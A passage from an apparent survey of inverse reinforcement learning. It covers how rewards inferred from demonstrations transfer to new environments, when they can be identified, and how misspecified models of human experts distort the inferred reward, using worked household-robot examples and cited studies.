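Under both rewards, the left door has a Q-value of 9 and the right door 7.2, so a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 goes left 86% of the time. Suppose builders change one transition so that the left door opens onto a cupboard where the run ends. The left door's Q-value drops to 0 under the "cups" reward, so the robot goes right, but it stays at 9 under the "doors" reward, and the robot walks into the cupboard.

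This may seem to contradict the proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Their result holds if the potential depends on the state the robot actually reaches. The "doors" reward depends only on the state and action, so it keeps paying for the old destination. In general, planning with such a reward in a new environment amounts to planning with the true reward plus an error of

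γ (E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)])

for each action, where the two averages are over where the action used to lead and where it leads now. The error is zero for actions whose outcomes haven't changed. Here Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the cupboard, so the error for the left door is 9.

Small changes do less harm. If the left door leads to the cupboard with probability p and otherwise to the kitchen, its true value is 9(1 − p). That is more than 7.2 as long as p is below 20%, so within that range the best door is the same under both rewards.

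### When a second environment settles the question

Demonstrations in the changed house would soon show that the "doors" reward is wrong. In that house, an owner who wants cups goes right 99.9% of the time. Under the "doors" reward, the owner would go right only 14% of the time, so the probability of going right in three runs in a row would be 0.3%.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this for entropy-regularised experts. One environment leaves one unknown number per state, the value V(s). If two experts share a reward but act under different dynamics, the reward computed from the first must equal the reward computed from the second:

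α log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ E₁[V₁(s′)] = α log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ E₂[V₂(s′)].

The policies and dynamics are known, so this is a set of linear equations, one for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. A grid with 100 squares and four actions gives 400 equations and 200 unknowns. In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so the learner can at best recover the reward up to a constant. It can do this if the dynamics differ enough.

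Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a test for "enough" that a program can run. The rank of the equations, meaning the number that are independent, must be 2S − 1, where S is the number of states. All 100 pairs of random environments they generated passed, as did a pair of 100-square grids in which the robot's moves went astray 40% of the time in one and 20% in the other.

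The second environment can be the same house if the second expert is less patient. In the original hall, an expert with γ = 0.5 goes left 73% of the time if cups matter and 86% if doors do. But the learner has to know how patient each expert is. In a toy domain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), every pair of discount factors had a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour, and about 40% of those rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

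Some parts of a reward can't be identified however many experts the learner observes. If the weather changes by itself, an owner who enjoys sunshine behaves exactly like one who doesn't, since no action brings the sun out. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of everything else. Because actions can't affect such a variable, the ambiguity is often harmless. They therefore also give a weaker test, which checks whether every reward that fits the observed environments leads to an optimal policy in a particular new one. This holds if an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward.

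In a grid where wind pushes the robot around, observing experts under four wind distributions was enough to predict behaviour under any other, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the equations had a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward fully, but observing experts in two environments was still enough to predict behaviour in a third with much larger random shocks. When Rolland and colleagues also told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, it could recover the reward exactly.

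### How different is different enough

These results assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two environments can pass the rank test and still be nearly useless together for inferring a reward that transfers.

Their example has a good room and a bad room. In the first environment, the robot has a 75% chance of ending up in the bad room whatever it does, so the expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward. In the second, the chance is 25%, but one action in the bad room raises it by a small amount b. The rank test passes for any b above zero. But if b is 0.05, an expert who wants the good room takes that action 48.9% of the time, and one who wants the bad room takes it 51.1% of the time. Telling them apart with 95%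 confidence takes about 5,000 recorded choices. A learner with fewer could easily infer the opposite of the true reward. In a third environment, where the robot can choose to stay in the good room, a robot with the reversed reward leaves 64% of the time, compared with 34% for the expert.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The shaping terms for one environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards, and demonstrations in that environment can't determine the true reward's component in that subspace. With demonstrations from two environments, only the component in the intersection of their subspaces remains undetermined. The rank test passes if the subspaces share only the constant rewards, but they may still be almost parallel. Principal angles measure how close to parallel they are. In the two-room example with b = 0.05, the relevant angle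 is about 1.9 degrees.

A two-dimensional example shows why the angle matters. Suppose that, because of sampling error, the learner knows only that the reward lies within a distance e of each of two crossing lines. The estimate can be wrong by up to 1.4e if the lines cross at 90 degrees, and by up to about 60e if they cross at 1.9 degrees.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove two guarantees with these angles. A reward learned from two experts transfers to any dynamics if the angle between their environments is large enough given the accuracy of the fit. A reward learned from one expert transfers to dynamics that differ only slightly from the original. Both results assume that every state has a minimum chance of being visited, which a handful of demonstrations rarely provides.

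*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of loss in a new environment. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't show up in any of the demonstrated ones, and more demonstrations in the same environments don't reduce it. This helps explain why, in the paper's tests, IRL from one environment did worse than behavioural cloning in new environments.

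The tests also included RIME, which imitates experts in several environments and then uses a single policy everywhere. With the evenly varied training sets, its worst loss in new environments was 4.91, much closer to the result for IRL that cycled through the environments than to the result for IRL trained in only one. Most of the gain with these sets seems to have come from training in several environments, whether or not the learner inferred a reward. With the uneven sets, RIME's worst loss rose to 24.47, no better than that of IRL trained in one environment.

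### Rewards that depend only on the state

In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine tried to get a transferable reward from a single environment. Their version of adversarial IRL splits the learned function into two parts,

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so that h can absorb the shaping and g, which depends only on the state, can serve as the reward elsewhere. In the hall, this excludes the "doors" reward, because a reward for being in the hall can't favour one door over the other.

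The method relies on certain conditions on the environment. Cao and colleagues found the original statement of these conditions imprecise and, on some readings, insufficient. In their corrected version, the true reward must depend only on the state. The dynamics must be deterministic, or each state must have as many independent actions as there are states that can follow it. All the states must also be linked. Two states are linked if the robot can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

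The hall fails the last condition. Every move from the hall leads to the kitchen or the study, and no other move does, so the owner's choices show only that the kitchen is worth 2 more than the study. Values of 2 and 0, 10 and 8, or −8 and −10 fit those choices equally well. When the left door leads to the cupboard, which is worth 0, the robot is indifferent under the first pair and enters the cupboard under the last. A third door from the hall to the cupboard would fix this, because the owner's rare visits would show how much worse the cupboard is.

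Restricting the reward to depend only on states also excludes preferences about actions, such as not wanting to use much power. Some behaviour then fits no state-only reward, because there are more equations than unknowns.

### Choosing a reward after seeing one environment

If a second environment isn't available, the learner needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, known as the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing rules into three groups. Some methods take any reward from the feasible set. Others choose the policy whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest. The rest minimise the average loss under a prior.

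Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the worst-case rule. They measure how much performance each use of the reward could lose because of the ambiguity, and maximise performance under the worst reward in the feasible set. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses this rule to decide which of two policies is better, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs. The rule is harder to apply to planning because the feasible set is unbounded, so the learner must limit the rewards, and the choice of limits can affect the answer. The optimisation is also hard in general.

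In their centroid paper, Lazzati and Metelli favour the average but object to the usual prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, because it favours some policies over others. Suppose one door leads to a room with several things to do and the other ends the run. Under a randomly drawn reward, entering the room is usually better, because the best of several random numbers tends to be above zero. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and advantages that a reward implies (an advantage is how much worse an action is than the best one), which gives every policy the same weight. The robot can then plan with the average reward, as it can with a Bayesian posterior. This average is the centroid of the limited set, and it has a simple formula.

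For a perfect expert, the centroid reward is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state, 0 for the other actions there, and 1/A for each of the A actions in unvisited states. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is log π(a | s), which restates the cloned policy as a reward. In the original environment, planning with the centroid gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward, without the expert's random mistakes.

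The number of demonstrations this takes depends heavily on the expert. Suppose there are nine squares and two actions, and the expert visits the rarest square in one run in ten. At 95% confidence, the bound requires 52 runs to recover a perfect expert's centroid exactly. For a noisy expert who takes each action at least 10% of the time, it requires about 340,000 runs to get within 0.5 of the centroid. Like the earlier bounds, this one is probably pessimistic.

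In a new environment, the centroid mostly makes the robot repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where each arrow moved the robot in the opposite direction from before. They also changed the starting state and the discount factor. The resulting policies closely resembled one designed to match the expert's visits and actions in the old environment as well as possible. The tests don't measure the centroid's loss under a true reward.

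None of the three rules solves the problem of the changed door, because the demonstrations don't show whether the owner valued the door or the cup behind it, and any choice between the two is a convention. Picking any feasible reward could give one for cups or one for doors. The centroid gives the left door −0.15, the right door −1.95 and the cups nothing, so the robot walks into the cupboard. Under the worst-case rule, if all rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the left door could be better than the right by up to 10.8 or worse by up to 7.2, and the safest policy goes left 60% of the time.

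### Carrying a reward into one known target

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, leave that choice to the user and study the errors that follow. The user supplies an anchor, which is a known reward for a reference action in each state. In medicine, this could be the reward for giving no treatment. The anchor picks out one reward from the feasible set, and the guarantees apply only to that reward. An anchor that sets the reward for taking either cup to zero would in effect select the "doors" reward.

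The learner has expert demonstrations from a source environment and recorded moves from a target environment, where the actions need not be the expert's. If it fits the source reward first and then plans with it in the target, any error in the fit carries into the plan. Hao and colleagues cancel most of that error by solving the source and target equations together.

For example, suppose the source equation is q = 0.5 + 0.9q, whose solution is 5, but the fit stops at 4.8. The right-hand side is then 4.82, which leaves a gap of 0.02. Dividing the gap by 1 − 0.9 gives 0.2, the amount by which the fit fell short, so the learner can add it back. Solving the equations together cancels this error automatically, to a first approximation, but it can't correct mistakes in the estimated source dynamics.

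The analysis assumes that the source expert follows the noise model and that the source data cover the states that matter in the target. The main version also assumes the expert's policy is known. Even with these assumptions, the bound on lost reward falls only as the fourth root of the amount of data, so reducing the bound to a tenth requires 10,000 times as much data.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and amount of randomness. The table shows the results with 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the least random target policy.

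| Measure | Reward first, then plan | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Lost reward | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The joint method estimated values far more accurately but reduced the lost reward by only about 2%. A variant that corrected the two-stage solution afterwards also lost 0.168, although its squared error in the reward was 18.6. In this test, a more accurate reward didn't necessarily lead to better treatment decisions. Even the smallest source data set contained far more than a handful of demonstrations, and a robot entering a new house has nowhere near 25,000 recorded episodes from that house.

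### What a few runs in one place can support

With few demonstrations, an inferred reward can fail in a new environment even when unlimited data would have identified the true one. In the cup room, a few runs can't distinguish a carpet weight of −5 from one of −7. But in a house where going round the carpet carries a penalty of 6, the best route crosses the carpet if the weight is −5 and goes round it if the weight is −7.

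A few runs can still be enough for planning in the same environment from a new start near the expert's routes, or in an environment where actions lead to nearly the same places as before. For larger changes, the learner needs information beyond those runs. For example, if the designer specifies that only cups can earn reward, this rules out the "doors" reward, and the robot avoids the cupboard as long as its reward estimate gives both cups a positive value. The methods in earlier sections that succeeded in new layouts also used outside information, such as the thousand other tasks in Xu and colleagues' work or the language model in GRACE.

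A robot that knows the old and new dynamics can tell when relying on the old reward is risky. The error formula from the hall example is zero wherever an action still leads to the same place, so the robot can list the actions that have changed. If its plan depends on none of them, and the demonstrations covered that part of the house, the old reward should still be a reasonable guide. If the plan goes through the left door, the robot should ask the owner for a demonstration in the changed house before following it.

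## What happens when the learner's assumptions are wrong

With enough demonstrations, a learner can recover from a poor prior, as long as the prior gives the true reward some probability. It may not recover if its model of how the expert acts is wrong, or if its list of possible rewards leaves out the true one. In these cases, which researchers call misspecification, more data can make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

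### A preference that more data hides

Suppose an expert at the fork mildly prefers left and goes left 70% of the time. The learner uses the three hypotheses from earlier with β = 2. Under these hypotheses, an expert who prefers left goes left 88% of the time, an indifferent one 50%, and one who prefers right 12%, none of which is close to 70%.

Each left turn multiplies the odds of "prefers left" against "indifferent" by 1.76, and each right turn divides them by 4.19. A learner that began with equal odds favours "indifferent" by about 29 to 1 after 100 turns, 70 of them left, and by more than 400 trillion to 1 after 1,000 turns in the same proportion.

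This happens because, as data accumulate, Bayes' rule concentrates probability on the hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the expert's true probabilities, whether or not that hypothesis describes the expert's goal correctly. The divergence per turn is 0.082 for "indifferent", 0.116 for "prefers left" and 0.916 for "prefers right". The gap of 0.034 between the first two shifts the odds toward "indifferent" by a factor of 29 over 100 turns.

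A learner with β = 0.85 correctly expects an expert who prefers left to go left 70% of the time. After the same 100 turns, it favours "prefers left" over "indifferent" by about 3,700 to 1. If it had begun with odds of 99 to 1 for "indifferent", it would still favour "prefers left" by 38 to 1. The table gives the chance that "prefers left" is the most probable hypothesis, starting from equal odds.

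| Turns observed | Learner assumes β = 2 | Learner assumes β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 78% |
| 5 | 53% | 53% |
| 100 | 38% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 13% | Over 99.9% |

The wrong model does as well as the right one with one, two, four or five observations, but much worse with three. A few-shot experiment could therefore miss a modelling error that matters a great deal once the robot has watched its owner for a year.

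The learner also fails because it allows only one strength of preference. If it could adjust the difference between the Q-values, it would keep β = 2 and infer a difference of 0.42 instead of 1. This estimate would have the wrong strength but would correctly rank left above right.

### Separating goals from mistakes

If the expert's reliability is unknown, a learner might try to infer it along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. Any policy is compatible with any reward, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is.

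For example, all of these pairs explain an owner who sends the robot to the cup:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Values reaching the cup | Plans well |
| Zero everywhere | Always produces this route, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action the owner takes, 0 for the rest | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Penalises reaching the cup | Does the opposite of what the reward favours |

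Watching the owner in other houses doesn't necessarily help, because an owner who hates the cup but always chooses the actions that are worst by their own preferences behaves exactly like one who loves the cup and plans well, wherever the cup is. If the robot can't rule out any reward, choosing a cautious policy won't protect it either, because under any policy there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

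Preferring simple explanations does not settle which pair in the table is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. Any pair that explains the policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second and third pairs come close to this minimum because they add almost nothing to the policy. The fourth is about as simple as the first because it only adds two minus signs.

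A realistic account of a person should take a longer program because it has to specify the person's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, more so for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the realistic account takes a longer program but don't prove it, and the whole result depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

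This is a strong argument against learning values from behaviour alone, which practical IRL doesn't attempt. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert rules out perverse planners from the start. Armstrong and Mindermann call such commitments normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. They hope that a few minimal assumptions will let a learner infer the rest from data. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

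### How far a small error can move the reward

Any usable assumption about people will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that in the worst case, a small error in the learner's model of people causes a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated.

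One of their theorems concerns an expert whose behaviour differs slightly from the model's prediction. If the model is continuous, as the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are, two rewards with almost opposite rankings can produce almost the same policy. At the fork with β = 1, an expert who gets 0.01 more for going left goes left 50.25% of the time, and one who gets 0.01 more for going right goes left 49.75% of the time. Requiring rewards to have a certain overall size doesn't help, because adding 1 to every reward increases that size without changing the behaviour.

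Skalse and Abate also showed that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the learner with a reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. To illustrate the mechanism they describe, suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.9 can walk straight to the exit or pass through a side room, and prefers the side room by 1. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 81 for entering the side room and −100 for leaving it fits this preference, because 81 − 0.8 × 100 = 1. At the correct discount factor, the same reward makes the side room worse by 9. If the learner assumes 0.89 instead, rewards of 891 and −1,000 have the same effect.

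Wrong dynamics cause a similar problem. Suppose the expert values a certain move at 1, and the robot's wheels never slip, but the learner thinks they slip one time in ten. A reward of −1 for a successful move and 19 for a slip averages 1 under the learner's assumption, but the robot would get −1 because its wheels never slip. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result about dynamics to any policy that can be computed from optimal Q-values.

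A wrong β, by contrast, does not harm the ranking of policies if the learner can rescale the reward, as it could at the fork. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error, while a model that assumes a perfect expert tolerates none.

These are worst-case results, and a single pair of rewards is enough to prove them. As the modelling error shrinks, the examples need ever larger rewards, which a learner that penalises large weights would avoid. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might prevent some of these failures, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

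Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they found an exception in tasks with continuous actions. For any data set, they can construct an expert who is very close to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This construction changes the expert's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data set, which they consider unlikely in practice.

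Their main theorem bounds the expected squared error in the reward's parameters by

(2/c) × KL,

where KL is the average divergence between the expert's true action probabilities and the learner's model of them, both computed for the true reward. The constant c is the smallest curvature of the negative log-probability of an action as the reward's parameters change. The theorem requires c to be above zero, and assumes that the data would identify a single reward if the model were right.

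The two papers reach different conclusions because Skalse and Abate's examples don't meet this condition. The examples use pairs of rewards that produce identical behaviour under the learner's model, so the curvature between them is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. A learner with a separate reward for every move also fails the condition, but one with only two features, "at the cup" and "on the carpet", may satisfy it if both weights affect the expert's route.

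Even when the condition holds, the bound can be weak. If each run in the cup room counts as one choice among six routes, and the carpet weight lies between −5 and 0, then c is 0.013. With a KL divergence of only 0.01, the bound would allow an error of about 1.2 in the weight.

### Biases that people have

Worst-case theorems don't show how much ordinary human biases harm reward inference. Chan, Critch and Dragan, in *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated several kinds of irrational expert in small random environments and a driving task. When the learner knew which kind of expert it was watching, the differences in how well it inferred the reward were fairly small, and some irrationalities even made the reward easier to infer. Wrongly treating every expert as Boltzmann-rational harmed inference far more.

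In one gridworld, an expert that looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes the expert saw both rewards concludes that the nearby one must be almost as good as the other. More runs from the same starting point would only strengthen this conclusion.

Hong and colleagues varied how biased their simulated experts were. The experts either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or cared too much about immediate rewards. In three gridworlds, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence between the expert and the learner's model of the expert. They found the same in Lunar Lander for experts who misjudged the power of the engines and for experts who were still learning.

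Hong and colleagues then collected runs from ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these runs and used it as the expert. They varied the learner's model of the expert from near-optimal play to the imitation policy itself. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the more accurate the inferred reward.

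This is encouraging, but the only unknown in the reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad, so the learner couldn't make the more complicated mistakes that Skalse and Abate describe. The imitated policy also averages over ten people, which may have removed some individual habits.

Most other IRL experiments use simulated experts that behave exactly as the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that data from people differ detectably from data generated with the standard models. People also change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from them, as in the teaching experiment described earlier.

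### Learning how people act from labelled examples

If a learner can't infer both the reward and the demonstrator's biases from behaviour alone, it can first train on tasks whose rewards are known, as in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). Each of these tasks comes with recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions.

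At the fork, the training data would include people known to prefer left, who went left 70% of the time, so the learner would treat 70% as a sign of that preference without anyone having to choose a β. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predicted reward approaches the average reward over the true posterior. Planning with that average gives the highest expected return, as in Bayesian IRL. The behaviour in the new task has to come from the same distribution as the behaviour in training.

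One method that infers a reward from demonstrations was tested on simulated robot arms with deliberately bad demonstrators. In one test, the task was to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal, as a person might point. Robots trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 means getting no closer to the goal and 1 means reaching it. Robots trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and those trained with three imitation methods scored 0 or less.

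Demonstrators who always aimed at the wrong place did little harm, as long as the error followed a pattern the network could reverse. Random errors were harder to correct because they destroy information about the goal. The method still did well with a single noisy demonstration of a new task.

The method needs few demonstrations of the new task but many labels beforehand. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. With 80 tasks and 1,000 labelled states for each, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.79 on a simple reaching task and from 0.78 to 0.27 on the pick-and-place task. In parts of the environment that the labels missed, the robot sometimes found places where the predicted reward was wrongly high.

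All the demonstrators were programs. To use the method with people at home, someone would have to give them tasks with known rewards and record what they do. A person told to fetch a blue cup may act more carefully than one fetching a cup for their own breakfast, and the learner would then misjudge what the second person wants. The reward labels resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's objection only if the link between goals and behaviour stays the same outside the training data.

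### Allowing for imperfect experts

A learner can also assume less about how mistakes arise. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit ε on how much reward each expert loses. They keep the set of rewards under which every expert's loss is within its limit, so adding an expert can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

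Suppose the preferred direction at the fork is worth 1 and the other 0. Going left 70% of the time loses 0.3 per turn if the expert prefers left, 0.7 if the expert prefers right, and nothing if the expert is indifferent. If the learner allows a loss of at most 0.4 per turn, it rules out "prefers right" and keeps the other two. To choose between them, Kim and colleagues pick the reward under which the expert most outperforms a poor policy, such as acting at random. The expert beats random choice by 0.2 per turn under "prefers left" and by nothing under "indifferent", so the learner correctly picks "prefers left".

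With a limit of 0.2, however, the learner would rule out "prefers left" and keep only "indifferent". More data would not correct this. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

Their method can recover the right set of rewards even if no expert is close to optimal, as long as the experts' mistakes differ enough. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each expert knew how to use only one portal and acted as if the others didn't exist. The table gives the loss that the truly optimal policy would have under the inferred reward, so lower is better.

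| Experts | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved because it rewards whatever the experts do often, and at each portal 19 of the 20 experts made the same mistake. In a second test, a language model learned to judge arithmetic solutions from five experts who could each use only one of five tools. It ranked the optimal solution above a nearly optimal one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL. The learner had 100 runs from each expert in the grid, so neither result shows how well the method would work with only a few demonstrations.

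The learner can also estimate β for each expert along with the reward, as some earlier methods do. This works for random mistakes. At the fork, a learner that considers both β = 0.85 and β = 2 soon settles on "prefers left" with β = 0.85. Estimating β works less well for systematic mistakes, because an expert who always walks past an unfamiliar portal looks like a reliable expert who dislikes portals.

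### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A posterior only compares the hypotheses the learner considers, so the learner can be confident in one that fits the data badly. In the first example, the learner favoured "indifferent" by 29 to 1, but an indifferent expert has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of going left at least 70 times in 100. Checking the winning hypothesis against the data would have exposed the problem. The same check is nearly useless after five turns, because an indifferent expert has a 19% chance of going left at least four times.

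*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats a low β as a sign that the robot's reward model can't explain a demonstration well. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over the reward's weights and β. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, the distribution concentrates on those weights and a high β. If every set explains it badly, the most probable β is low for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights because behaviour alone can't separate that size from β.

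One example is a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's reward estimate used three features: how efficient the motion is, how close the cup is to the table, and how close the cup is to a laptop.

| Demonstration | Inferred weights | Inferred β |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated and perfect, cup kept near the table | Correct | Highest available |
| By a person, cup kept near the table | Correct, with less certainty | Moderately high |
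| Simulated and perfect, cup kept away from a person's body | Spread over all possibilities | Lowest available |

In this example, the robot could distinguish a clumsy demonstration of a familiar goal from a perfect demonstration of an unfamiliar one. It needed only one demonstration of each, because an arm's path contains much more information than a single turn at a fork.

The warning can fail when a wrong hypothesis fits the data. If the owner steers around the carpet because a cat is asleep on it, "stay off the carpet" fits the run perfectly, so the inferred β is high. The robot would need to see runs without the cat there to detect the mistake. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to get worse as the set of possible rewards grows, because a flexible reward can fit almost any single demonstration.

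A low β can also have more than one cause. An owner who goes left 70% of the time may be careless, or may always go left unless the cat is in the way, which happens on 30% of days. If the robot doesn't record where the cat is, both explanations fit the data equally well. If the cat is the cause, treating the right turns as noise would discard evidence that the robot is missing a variable that affects the owner's choice.

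### Adding the missing feature

A robot that suspects a feature is missing can ask a person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) and the later *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks when its estimate of β falls below a threshold. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from right above the laptop to well away from it. A network learns the feature from several such movements, and the robot then fits the reward again with the feature included. The robot therefore learns what matters separately from how much it matters, whereas a complete demonstration mixes the two. The later paper also tested whether people new to the method could teach useful features.

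Teaching a feature takes extra effort from the person, who also has to know which feature is missing. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) learns the reward directly from several kinds of feedback, without a list of features. It did better than feature teaching whenever a feature was missing, even though feature teaching had ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. A simulated person supplied the feedback, so the comparison doesn't show which method people would find easier. Language models can also suggest missing features, as described earlier.

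Sometimes the feature is on the list but the demonstrations provide little information about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who carefully keeps a coffee mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. Ordinary IRL would treat this inattention as a preference. The paper's robot instead uses patterns in the demonstrations to sort features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant, and a language model helps identify the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, starts again with a flat prior for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.

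The robot then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, explaining which features to pay attention to. The flat prior makes questions about the poorly taught features the most informative, so the robot tends to ask about those. In simulation, this prior improved results by up to 30.8% over standard preference learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the prior and the explanations each made the inferred reward significantly more accurate, and they worked better together. The method still needs a list of candidate features, so it could learn how much an owner minds the carpet if that feature is listed, but it wouldn't discover an unlisted feature such as the cat.
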